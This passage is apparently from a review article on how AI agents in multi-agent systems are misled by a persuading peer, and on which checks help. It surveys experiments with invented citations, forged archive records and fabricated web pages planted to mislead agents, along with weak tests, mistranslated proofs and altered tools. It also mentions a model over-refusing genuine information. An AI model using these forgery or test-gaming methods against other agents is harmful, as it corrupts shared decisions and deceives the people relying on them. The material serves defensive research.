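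A poor fit between claim and source seems to matter more than the source's reputation. On legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 erred in 6.99% of cases with a legal citation and 35.69% with a citation from another field. The models were most vulnerable on general knowledge, where Llama and Claude had error rates of over 77% on true claims with invented citations. An academic reference for an everyday fact may look suspicious. An invented article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*, so a persuader has little reason to invent a prestigious source for these models.

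The position of the citation made more difference. Opening with "According to" and the source was the most or second most harmful format in five of the seven models, while giving only an author and a year was the least harmful in six. Each model responded to a single prompt without interacting with other agents, so it could not ask for the source or hear from a peer that had read it.

### Retrieval can help the persuader

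Developers often connect a model to a search system that finds passages and adds them to its prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This should make an honest agent's claims easier to check, but a persuader can use it too. In experiments by Kraidia and colleagues, one adversarial agent reduced a debating group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Retrieval could strengthen the attack by making flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the retrieved material was poor. Adding agents or debate rounds did not reliably defend against the attack either.

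An evidence rule that only requires a citation would probably make this worse. It would reward the persuader for adding material that makes its argument look researched, without helping the receiver tell whether that material is relevant. To catch poor retrieval, the receiver has to check whether the passage supports the claim, which matching the quotation to its source can't show.

Kraidia and colleagues report the same kind of amplification from best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several arguments and sends the most persuasive one. In Khan and colleagues' debates, however, judges became more accurate as the same technique made the debaters more persuasive. Both debaters had been optimized and had access to the story, and the judge could see which quotations were real. When a single consultant argued alone, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. A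 group with one persuader and several agents that are not trying to persuade anyone is closer to the consultancy, so the improvement seen in debate may not carry over.

Honest agents' citations can also be less informative than they look. Khurana and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Dassen and colleagues that, for up to 57% of citations in retrieval systems, the model produced its answer first and attached the source afterward. This figure doesn't measure how often the sources support the claims, since a source found later can still be a good one. But a receiver shouldn't take a citation as a record of how its peer reached a conclusion.

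A group can reduce these risks by checking sources before the receiver reads the message. The software could look up each source, check each quotation against it, and pass on only the quotations that match, along with the surrounding text. The payment agent would then see the whole sentence in section 4, including the condition about returned goods. Judges did well with quotations alone, so it might also help if the payment agent read the passage and decided what it shows before reading the coding agent's argument.

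## Receivers that look up the evidence themselves

A receiver can also search the source itself instead of relying on its peer's excerpt, or a separate verifier can search and report back. With this independent lookup, the persuader no longer chooses which passages count as evidence. For example, if the payment agent opens the refund policy instead of relying on the half-sentence the coding agent quoted, it will see the condition about returned goods, and it may find a newer version of the policy in the same folder.

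Some models resist persuasion much better when they can see the source. In the workshop paper *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had 13 models answer 180 questions from short source texts. A peer posing as an expert then argued for the wrong answer and gave a citation. While the source stayed in view, 12 of the models never dropped a correct answer, but GPT-3.5-turbo dropped 90. When the experimenters removed the source before the peer's message, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to the wrong answer on 112 questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 179. Gemini also got 45 wrong without the source when no peer argued. Several stronger models, including GPT-5.5, resisted the peer even without the source.

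In that test, the receiver was given a genuine source. A receiver that does its own search may find nothing, or it may find several documents that contradict each other.

### Systems that search and compare

Researchers have built several debate systems around outside evidence, mostly to correct honest mistakes. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one fact-checking agent searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each search returns three documents. After every round, each agent reads its opponent's answer and can rewrite its query before searching again. The debate ends early if the agents agree and their answers score well enough on two automatic measures. Otherwise, a judge model decides after three rounds.

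One of those measures, faithfulness, is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved documents support. An answer with eight supported statements out of ten scores 0.8, which is above the system's threshold of 0.7. The measure compares the answer only with the documents, so an answer that accurately repeats a forged document would score 1.

With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, Tool-MAD averaged 71.0% accuracy on four sets of 200 claims. An earlier system that retrieves evidence once, before the debate starts, averaged 68.0%, and a debate without retrieval averaged 52.9%. Using two different tools helped more than rewriting queries. On one set, accuracy was 71.5% with both tools and 60.5% when both agents used the same tool, regardless of which one. Rewriting queries added at most 2.5 points, or five claims in 200. No agent in these experiments was trying to mislead another,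 so the results apply only to honest error.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, a method for handling retrieved documents that contradict each other. Each document gets its own agent, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator model compares the answers and writes a summary, and the agents can then revise their answers. Because each agent reads separately, the aggregator still considers a true answer found in one document when three others contradict it.

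The researchers tested the system on documents in which a plausible wrong name or date replaces the correct one. On FaithEval, an existing test set of this kind, GPT-4o-mini answered 31.0% of questions correctly with no documents and 21.0% with all of them in a single prompt. With MADAM-RAG, it answered 38.5% correctly. On questions from the researchers' own test set, every method became less accurate as the number of false documents per question rose from one to three, though MADAM-RAG stayed ahead. None of the agents had instructions to deceive, but an agent that has read only a false document will still argue for it, and the design guarantees that agent a place in the debate.

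In DebateCV (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Debating Truth*), two debaters receive the same evidence about a claim. One defends the claim, the other attacks it, and a moderator gives the verdict. The system does not search for evidence itself. The table shows the accuracy on 500 real claims when GPT-4o gave the verdict without special training.

| Method | Evidence chosen by human fact-checkers | Automatically retrieved evidence | No evidence |
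|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Two cooperating agents | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| DebateCV | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |

Debaters who opposed each other were barely more accurate than those who cooperated, while better evidence raised accuracy by about 18 points for both. Training a smaller moderator on simulated debates raised accuracy further, to 83.4% with the fact-checkers' evidence and 72.0% with retrieved evidence.

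One DebateCV debater often has to defend a false position, so the system faces a kind of persuader. But that debater can only interpret evidence that its opponent also has, and the experiments included irrelevant evidence but no forgeries. A persuader that can add material to the sources that agents search is a harder test.

### A forged record among genuine ones

Wang and Mannby ran that test on two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They wrote 180 fictional facts, such as who designed a certain agreement, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. A store of files contained a genuine record of each fact, and each question offered two names, both of which appeared in the text. They then added forged records supporting the wrong name and left the genuine one in place.

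Every forgery except those in one control had the same two flaws. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked the archive's accession line, which every genuine record had. A careful reader could therefore reject it without outside knowledge.

Both products let a main agent hand work to sub-agents, separate model instances that do a task and report back. The experimenters compared a strong model that searched the files itself with the same model when it had to rely on a sub-agent's report. In Claude Code, the strong model was Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The "same-tier" runs used a second copy of the strong model as the sub-agent. The table gives the number of harmful revisions out of 180, with a dash for conditions the experimenters did not run.

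| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker sub-agent | Strong model with same-tier sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
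| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

In the second row, Opus 5 made one mistake when it read the files itself, 75 when Haiku read them, and none when another Opus 5 did. Delegation alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, and delegating a search over files with no forgeries produced none in either product. In a simple test program that the researchers wrote, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 92 facts with the much weaker GPT-5-nano as its reader and on 6 with a second GPT-5.5.

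The paper's title slightly overstates the pattern. Haiku alone accepted the combined forgeries on 136 facts, while the system made 75 errors, so the system was safer than its weakest member but far less safe than its strongest. The errors were also hard to predict. Haiku alone had handled 18 of those 75 facts correctly. Repeated measurements on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

The lower rows show that strong models are not always safe readers. Wang and Mannby stress that strong models reading alone made only two harmful revisions in 1,080 trials, but that count excludes the correction notices and the combined forgeries in Codex. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the correction notice on 172 of 180 facts, although both flaws were detectable. Its resistance to the archivist's note did not predict this result.

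Delegation had the same effect with other kinds of documents. In small trials with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, the main agent made no errors when it read the files itself. When it delegated the reading to a weaker reader, it was wrong on 8, 10 and 14 of 20 facts, respectively. The policy archive, where delegation did the most harm, most resembles the payment agent's refund policy.

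### What a summary leaves out

Claude Code passes on the sub-agent's messages, so the researchers could see what information the main agent received. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180. The main agent adopted the false claim in 22% of the runs where Haiku's report mentioned the problem (21 of 96) and in 64% of the runs where it didn't (54 of 84).

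A report that keeps the warning therefore seems to help, but less than opening the file does. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody randomly assigned which reports kept the warning, and Haiku may have left it out in cases that were already harder. With the archivist's note, only 55 reports mentioned the missing provenance, and the error rates were too close to tell apart, at 7% with the warning and 13% without it.

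As another explanation, Wang and Mannby hypothesize that the main agent may have had no occasion to check the evidence once it had a finished report. With the combined forgeries, it took an average of 6.3 steps with its tools when it searched the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. After delegating, it could still have asked for the genuine record and compared the dates. The attack did not carry over to a code repository, where a single text search would check the claim.

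Whether a model accepts a report also depends on how the report arrives. The researchers gave models the same false report either as the result of a tool call to a sub-agent or as a message from a peer. The models accepted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it came from the sub-agent and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came from the peer. In a related comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected every false peer message but accepted the same content from a sub-agent.

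A sub-agent's report is testimony, even when software delivers it through the same channel as a test result or a database entry and so makes it look more reliable. An evidence rule should therefore classify a message by who wrote its content, not by the channel that carried it. If the payment agent asks a cheap sub-agent to read the refund policy, the payment agent still needs the passage itself, along with the file's name, date and author.

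### Quoting, asserting and being suspicious

In a simulated chain, Wang and Mannby had an attacker mislead a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to a strong aggregator that had seen neither the attack nor the source. Five aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 cases in which the attack had fooled the worker. When the experimenters gave them the source, all five were right in all 780 cases, although the workers were wrong as often as before.

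The researchers then compared two kinds of verifier in simulation, using three receiving models. A verifier that retrieved the source and quoted it cut harmful revisions to 0 of 180 for every model. One that only asserted the correct answer did measurably worse with GPT-4o-mini but about as well with the other two models, so the experiment doesn't show that quoting the source made a difference for those two.

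That result is only partly reassuring, because the verifier that gave no evidence was always right. A receiver that believes a correct verifier without evidence might also believe a mistaken or compromised one. The aggregators in the chain made this mistake when they trusted their workers' claims without evidence. A quotation lets the receiver notice when the verifier is wrong, which it never needed to do in these trials.

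They also tried defenses in a real coding product, with 40 runs of each:

| Defense | Harmful revisions out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The sub-agent must quote the original record | 3 |
| A verifier hears only that the files may be unreliable | 1 |
| The main agent reads the record itself | 0 |

All three defenses worked, but 40 runs are too few to rank them. Wang and Mannby conclude that suspicion alone was enough. It probably was for these forgeries, because a suspicious reader could find a wrong date and a missing line in them. But the experiment counted only wrong revisions, and archives also issue genuine corrections. A receiver that distrusted every correction would have scored just as well, even though it would be wrong whenever a record had really changed.

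### A forgery without flaws

Models that looked up the evidence themselves were still almost always fooled when the forgery looked authentic. The researchers gave the forged correction notice a plausible date and an accession line, then let the strong models search the files themselves. Opus 5 in Claude Code gave the wrong answer on 175 of 180 facts, and GPT-5.6-sol in Codex was wrong on all 180. Delegating to a weaker model barely changed the results, with 173 and 180 errors respectively.

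In the acceptance model above, *f* is the rate at which a check wrongly passes a lie. For Opus 5 and this type of notice, *f* was 17% when the forgery contained flaws and 97% when they were removed. The reader, the files and the instructions were the same in both cases, so a low error rate against clumsy forgeries is weak evidence of how a check will perform against better ones. A persuader that knows what the check looks for can correct the date.

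The models do not seem to have been careless here, since anyone who finds a record and a later, properly catalogued notice correcting it should normally follow the notice. The models could not tell from the two documents which one an attacker had written, so reading them more closely or quoting them in full would not have helped.

The test forced a choice between two names, whereas a payment agent that finds two conflicting versions of the refund policy can return "undecided" and ask a person. That would turn many of these errors into delays. But the agent would have to treat the conflict as a reason to stop, and a notice that claims to replace the older record is designed to make the conflict look resolved. The better protection is information from outside the documents, such as a list of who may write to the folder or a history of changes that the coding agent can't edit.

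Strong models may be especially exposed to this kind of attack. Wang and Mannby measured how often 18 models gave up a correct answer because of a forged document, and how often they did so because of a peer's bare assertion. Some of the results were:

| Model | Misled by a forged document | Misled by a peer's assertion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 0% |
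| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 13% |

The two rates had a rank correlation of −0.76 across all 18 models, and the models that were best at ignoring unsupported claims were usually the most willing to follow a document. An evidence rule requires both behaviors, so it shifts the persuader's effort from arguing to forging documents. Llama's low figure doesn't necessarily mean that it detected the forgeries, since a model that mostly ignores new documents would also have one.

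### Searching the open web

The files in those experiments had a limited set of authors, but anyone can publish a page on the open web that a searching agent may find. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, placed fabricated pages among real search results and asked 13 models for advice on health, finance, legal problems and consumer software. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the product or service that the pages promoted. Each model faced 264 attacked cases, and no model ever made the recommendation without the fabricated pages.

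Success rates ranged from 0.0% to 31.4% and averaged 13.4%. The experimenters made the fabricated pages appear whenever the agent searched for the topic, so these figures don't account for the difficulty of getting a page into real search results. The table lists the success rate and average number of searches for some of the models.

| Model | Searches per question | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
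| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.31 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.36 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.90 | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.60 | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.69 | 31.4% |

Searching more did not reliably protect a model, probably because follow-up searches on the same topic returned the same fabricated pages. How a model used the results mattered more. Sonnet often identified pages that looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4 mini searched so little that Chen and colleagues think it relied mainly on what it had learned in training. Relying on training works for advice about well-known software but not for a private fact such as Alice's approval.

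Hidden instructions telling the agent what to recommend almost never worked. Pages that looked like evidence worked much more often, especially when several seemed to agree. With Gemini 3 Flash, one such page succeeded in 39% of cases, two different pages in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating the same page or changing its position in the results had little effect. Giving several sources more weight than one repeated source was reasonable, but the model could not detect that a single author had written them all.

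In the most elaborate type of attack, 15% of the attempts that failed by this measure still moved the model's answer noticeably toward the promoted product without an outright recommendation. Asking a model to review its own answer is a poor safeguard. On questions about consumer software, models gave their own corrupted answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside model that had no information about the attack gave them 0.30.

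Chen and colleagues tested two defenses on three of the more vulnerable models. One was a prompt instructing the agent to rank sources by quality, treat web content as possibly hostile, and require two or three independent sources for a claim. The other was the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework.

| Model | No defense | Defense prompt | OpenClaw setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
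| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models but left a considerable risk, perhaps partly because a group of fabricated pages can appear to satisfy its demand for several independent sources. OpenClaw's setup helped two models and slightly hurt the third. It raised Gemini's failure rate by 31.8 points against pages posing as institutions, so a defense that works for one receiver may not work for another. The researchers recommend checking where pages come from and whether they are independent, but did not test such a check.

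Another option is to block sites that outsiders can edit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied systems in which several agents search the web and write a report with citations. Three open systems retrieved between 17% and 23% of their pages from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The researchers then simulated changes to these pages. In one system, a single altered page appeared in about 61% of runs. The report cited the page every time it appeared, and about half of those reports also named the fictional product it promoted.

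Those systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a newer model might have been less vulnerable. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, because useful accounts of people's experience are often on those pages. Simple filters for unusual text in the retrieved pages or finished reports did not reliably detect the attack.

Strong suspicion can also lead a model to reject genuine information, as Chen and colleagues found in a small test. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten situations, such as handling payroll. With only genuine search results, Sonnet wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight cases and gave no useful answer in any of the ten, while GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly. When the experimenters added fabricated pages about a nonexistent add-on, Sonnet refused every time, while GPT-5.4 mini always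 recommended the add-on and supplied the installation command.

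## Tests, queries and proofs that a receiver can run

If a claim is about what some code does or what a database contains, running the code or querying the database is usually better evidence than a document about it. Anyone who can edit a folder or publish a web page can forge a document, but they can't simply write down the result of a calculation that the receiver runs itself. The receiver still depends on whoever chose the test and on the tool that reports the result.

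### Testing a refund function

Suppose the shop gives a full refund up to and including the 30th day after purchase, and nothing after that. The coding agent writes a function for this rule, adds a test, and tells the payment agent, "this function is correct."

```python
def refund(price, days):
    return price if days < 30 else 0

def test_refund():
    assert refund(100, 10) == 100
```

The test passes because it checks only day 10, but the function is wrong. The code has "less than 30" where the policy requires "30 or less", so a customer who returns the goods on day 30 gets nothing.

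The coding agent wrote both the function and the test. If it misread the policy, it probably made the same mistake in both. A persuader would choose day 10 on purpose. The payment agent or a separate testing agent should write the tests from the policy, without looking at the code. That agent would then test days 30 and 31, where the correct amount changes.

The payment agent has to run the tests itself unless it has proof, such as a signed log, that another agent ran them. A peer's code could delete files or interfere with the test, so the payment agent should run it in an isolated environment with no access to money or customer data.

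Even careful tests cover only the inputs they try. Tests on days 10, 30 and 31 would catch this bug but miss one that affects only prices above $1,000. If the tests pass, the receiver should accept only that this version returned the expected amount for a few inputs, not that the function is correct for every possible input.

### What a passing exit code establishes

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code to the software that started it. By convention, 0 means success, and a test runner normally returns 0 if no test failed. An exit code of 0 alone is weak evidence that the code works. An empty Python test passes, and so does a test of some unrelated function. If the runner skips every test, none of them fails. Pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, returns 5 instead of 0 when it finds no tests, but adding one empty test makes it return 0. The code under test can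 also shut down the program with exit code 0 before any test has run.

The payment agent should therefore check which tests ran and what they compared. If it suspects the coding agent, it should run the tests in a separate process from the code, because hostile code in the same process could print a false list of passing tests. The separate test program can send inputs to the function and compare the answers itself.

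The receiver can expose an empty or irrelevant test by running it on code known to be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software fixes, does this by design. Each problem has one set of tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. A second set passes both before and after, to confirm that the fix broke nothing else. An empty test can't belong to the first set, because it would pass on the old code.

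If the refund function has no older version, the payment agent can make a faulty copy, for example by changing 30 to 5. The day-10 test fails on that copy, as it should, but still misses the real bug. This method is more reliable for detecting empty tests than for detecting tests that cover too little.

Even widely used benchmarks have tests with low coverage, which can let an incomplete fix pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, and five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. Low coverage was the problem the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while a parallel review by AI agents found 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on failed attempts, and an incomplete fix that passes leaves no failure to examine.

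### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail code that does what was requested. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to avoid this. Its 500 problems came from a pool of 1,699, each reviewed by three experts. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for at least 59.4% of the 138.

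In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A working solution with any other function name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had requested. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

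The auditors picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so 59.4% is not the failure rate for this benchmark or for tests in general. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, which is still a lot for a set that experts had already screened.

Flawed tests can also favor an agent that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. In a group of agents, an honest agent could fail such a test while a compromised one that had read the test file passed.

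The acceptance model above assumed that a check never rejects a true claim. If it wrongly fails a share *r* of the true claims it can decide, the receiver accepts

q(1 − r)v + (1 − q)u

of all true claims. At the model's starting values, an *r* of 0.16 lowers the figure from 88% to 75%.

The error message often helps separate the two kinds of failure. If a test fails because it calls a function whose name nobody specified, that is little evidence of whether the refund rule works, so the payment agent should treat the result as undecided. A refund of $0 on day 30 is a real failure. But if receivers can dismiss failures, a persuader will argue that every failed test is a bad test. It is safer to correct the test and run it again than to let the coding agent or a model judge argue that the failure doesn't count.

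### What a formal proof establishes

Unlike a handful of tests, a proof can cover every input. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a core program called the kernel checks each proof. However, someone has to translate the original claim into Lean, and the kernel confirms only the translated statement.

Suppose the coding agent claims to have proved that a refund, defined as the price minus a return fee, is never negative. If the Lean statement uses natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero, so a $20 price minus a $25 fee equals 0 and the theorem is trivially true. If the shop's software uses ordinary integers, it will calculate −5 and charge the customer. The proof is valid, but it uses a different kind of subtraction from the software.

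*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical discovery, lists truncated subtraction, missing assumptions and wrong quantifiers (such as "some" in place of "every") among common translation errors.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such errors in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these collections, which contain 10,318 problems in total. Some versions are copies of others and some warnings are false alarms, so these figures do not give an error rate. But 398 of the findings came with a machine-checkable certificate of the defect.

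Some of the defective theorems were vacuous, like an empty test, because their assumptions contradicted each other and anything follows from a contradiction. One problem assumed that a property never held for smaller numbers, although Lean could easily prove that it did.

Another 199 findings, all in one collection, involved axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If a file declares the claim itself as an axiom, an agent can "prove" the claim by citing it. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and a receiver should read that list before accepting the result. The receiver should also use an up-to-date version of Lean, because a bug in versions before 4.20.0 let one command report success without the usual kernel check. The bug affected at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs.

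Translation errors have affected research mathematics too. An AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

To check the translation, a reader still has to compare the formal statement with the words. *LeanReviewBench* (Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) tests language models on this task. On 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Its warnings could help a person decide which statements to read first, but they are too unreliable to accept or reject a proof automatically. A receiver can avoid part of the problem by writing its own formal statement before anyone starts on the proof, so that a persuader can't choose a weaker one.

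### Queries that leave something out

A database query is a less simple check than it seems, because the receiver usually reads text that another piece of software, a formatter, has produced from the result, and this text can omit something important.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports several such omissions in a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When an agent searched for documents from 1920, the tool returned 20 and the formatter wrote "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772 from that year. Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document when it had searched at most the first million characters of each field.

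Jeffries then gave three models the same tool results in two wordings, one that omitted details and one that included them. In a separate test, three verifier models judged whether the tool output supported a fixed false answer, and only the wording of the output changed.

| Missing detail | Agents' unsupported claims, detail omitted | Agents' unsupported claims, detail shown | False answers accepted, detail omitted | False answers accepted, detail shown |
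|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the text was not searched | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| More results exist | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A page number is an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an ID belongs to | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three kinds of omission, the verifiers initially accepted false answers 90 out of 90 times, then rejected them 90 out of 90 times. Their initial judgments were reasonable because the text in front of them supported the false answers. A second reader therefore helps little when both readers depend on the same incomplete text.

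The new wording sometimes also included instructions, such as not to say that a term was absent from the document, so the improvement may not come from the added facts alone. Jeffries chose cases from known defects in one system, so the results do not show how common such defects are.

In another experiment, verifiers judged 46 false answers that agents had actually written. They accepted 96% when asked whether the tool output supported the answer, and 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. When the missing facts were added, they accepted 61% on the first question and none on the second (0 of 92 verdicts). A verifier therefore needs both the additional evidence and a question that allows it to use that evidence.

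Better wording barely reduced agents' confusion between two kinds of ID number. The archive numbered its documents and its scanned pages separately, and nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for something else. Agents kept using document numbers as scan numbers, even when the output labelled the numbers. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the difference, for instance by rejecting a document number where it expects a scan number.

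No one in this study tried to mislead the agents, but a persuader could exploit the same defects. For example, it could ask the payment agent to check a customer's refund history with the tool that shows only the latest 20 entries.

### Checking a tool by using it again

A tool can also return a result that looks complete but is wrong. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, simulated this by leaving small data tables unchanged but altering what the tool returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. The tool still reported success. They compared four protocols on 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and altering one tool result per task.

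| Protocol | What happens after the first run | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Double-pass | A second run starts from scratch | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification-only | A second run checks the first answer against the source | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Generic Guard | As above, with a checklist for both runs | 97% | 40 seconds |

Starting again worked at least as well as explicit verification, probably because the second run could get an unaltered result. The ranking of the three longer protocols is uncertain because human and automatic grading disagreed. On 20 tasks that people also graded, they gave Verification-only 100%, while the automatic scoring had given it 80%.

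In a further test, the second run's accuracy depended heavily on the evidence available to it. With clean evidence, a fresh attempt was right in all 48 cases and a review of the first attempt was right in 47. When the tool again altered all the relevant evidence, both scored 0 of 48.

Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which follow-up results could be wrong too. In 101 of them, the agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant follow-up result was corrupted. Repeating a query protects against a temporary fault but not against a tool that is wrong every time.

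Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, used repetition to decide whether to accept search results. For each query, their software draws two results and divides the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If this overlap is at least 0.5, the agent receives the result. Otherwise, it gets a message that the search found nothing.

In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the rule never accepted a corrupted result. Its effect on the model's answers was less impressive, and answers from Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, got worse. The table shows the change in F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an answer's words match the correct answer.

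| Corrupted results | Results accepted with Qwen | Change for Qwen | Change for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | 23% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | 8% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

The acceptance rates are close to the probabilities that both draws are clean (49%, 25% and 9%). The rule therefore discards many clean results because the other draw was corrupted. At 70% corruption, an agent without the rule would get a clean result 30% of the time.

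After a rejection, the agent has to rely on what it already knows. Without search results, Qwen scored 22.3 and Llama 2.9, which probably explains much of the difference between them. At 70% corruption, the rule improved Qwen's results by 50 points on questions it could answer without searching and lowered them by 5.4 points on the rest, though the drop could be due to chance. On a private fact such as Alice's approval, the payment agent, like Llama, has little knowledge of its own to rely on, so it should stop and ask after a rejection.

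The perfect record against corrupted results also depends on how the experiment produced them. A tool that gives the same wrong answer twice has an overlap of 1 and passes. Two contradictory answers can also pass. "Refund 17 approved by Alice" and "Refund 17 rejected by Alice" share four of their six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67. For a database entry, the software should compare the relevant fields and require an exact match.

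### Tools that someone has replaced

An attacker can replace a trusted tool with another that has the same name and description. Agents often choose tools by their descriptions, so they have no way to notice the swap. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose recognizing a tool by what it does. When an operator first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it test inputs, called probes, and stores the responses. Before a later use, it repeats some of the probes and compares the new responses with the stored ones. If they differ too much, it rejects the tool.

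The researchers tested this on 16 tasks in which an agent used tools that had been swapped for faulty versions. Without ProbeID, 93 of 1,476 calls returned wrong values, and 15 of the 16 tasks received at least one. With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 calls returned wrong values, 9 tasks received at least one, and the system refused another 102 calls. The benchmark's success score was perfect in both cases, so it did not reflect the wrong values.

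All the remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never reached the changed behavior. One tool had to store data before the fault could appear, and the probes only queried data that did not exist. More of the same probes would not have helped, just as repeating the day-10 test would never reveal the refund bug on day 30.

Random probes have the same advantage here as the random checks in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. If a replacement tool responds correctly to a share *ρ* of inputs, it passes *m* random probes with probability *ρ^m*. A tool that is right 95% of the time passes 32 probes in about 19% of attempts and 64 probes in about 4%. An attacker that knows the probes in advance can pass every time, and so can a coding agent that knows which tests the payment agent will run.

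ProbeID relies on the original tool having been sound, and it can't detect effects that leave the responses unchanged, such as secretly copying customer data. Honest updates can also trigger it. Chen and colleagues found that 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses over eleven weeks while their recorded version numbers stayed the same, and none of the changes was evidence of an attack. A payment agent that finds such a change should treat the tool's results as undecided until someone has examined the new version and recorded its responses.

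## Signed records of what an agent did

The payment agent can rerun a test, but it can't rerun a past event such as Alice's approval. It needs a record of that event, and it has to know that the coding agent didn't write or alter the record. Digital signatures seem like the obvious tool. The signer uses a secret private key to sign a message and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message.

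Suppose the coding agent signs its message about the tests and Alice's approval. The signature proves that the coding agent sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way. It doesn't prove that the message is true, because the coding agent can sign a false statement. An encrypted connection has the same limitation. The payment agent needs an attested record, which is a log entry about an agent's action, written and signed by a party that agent does not control.

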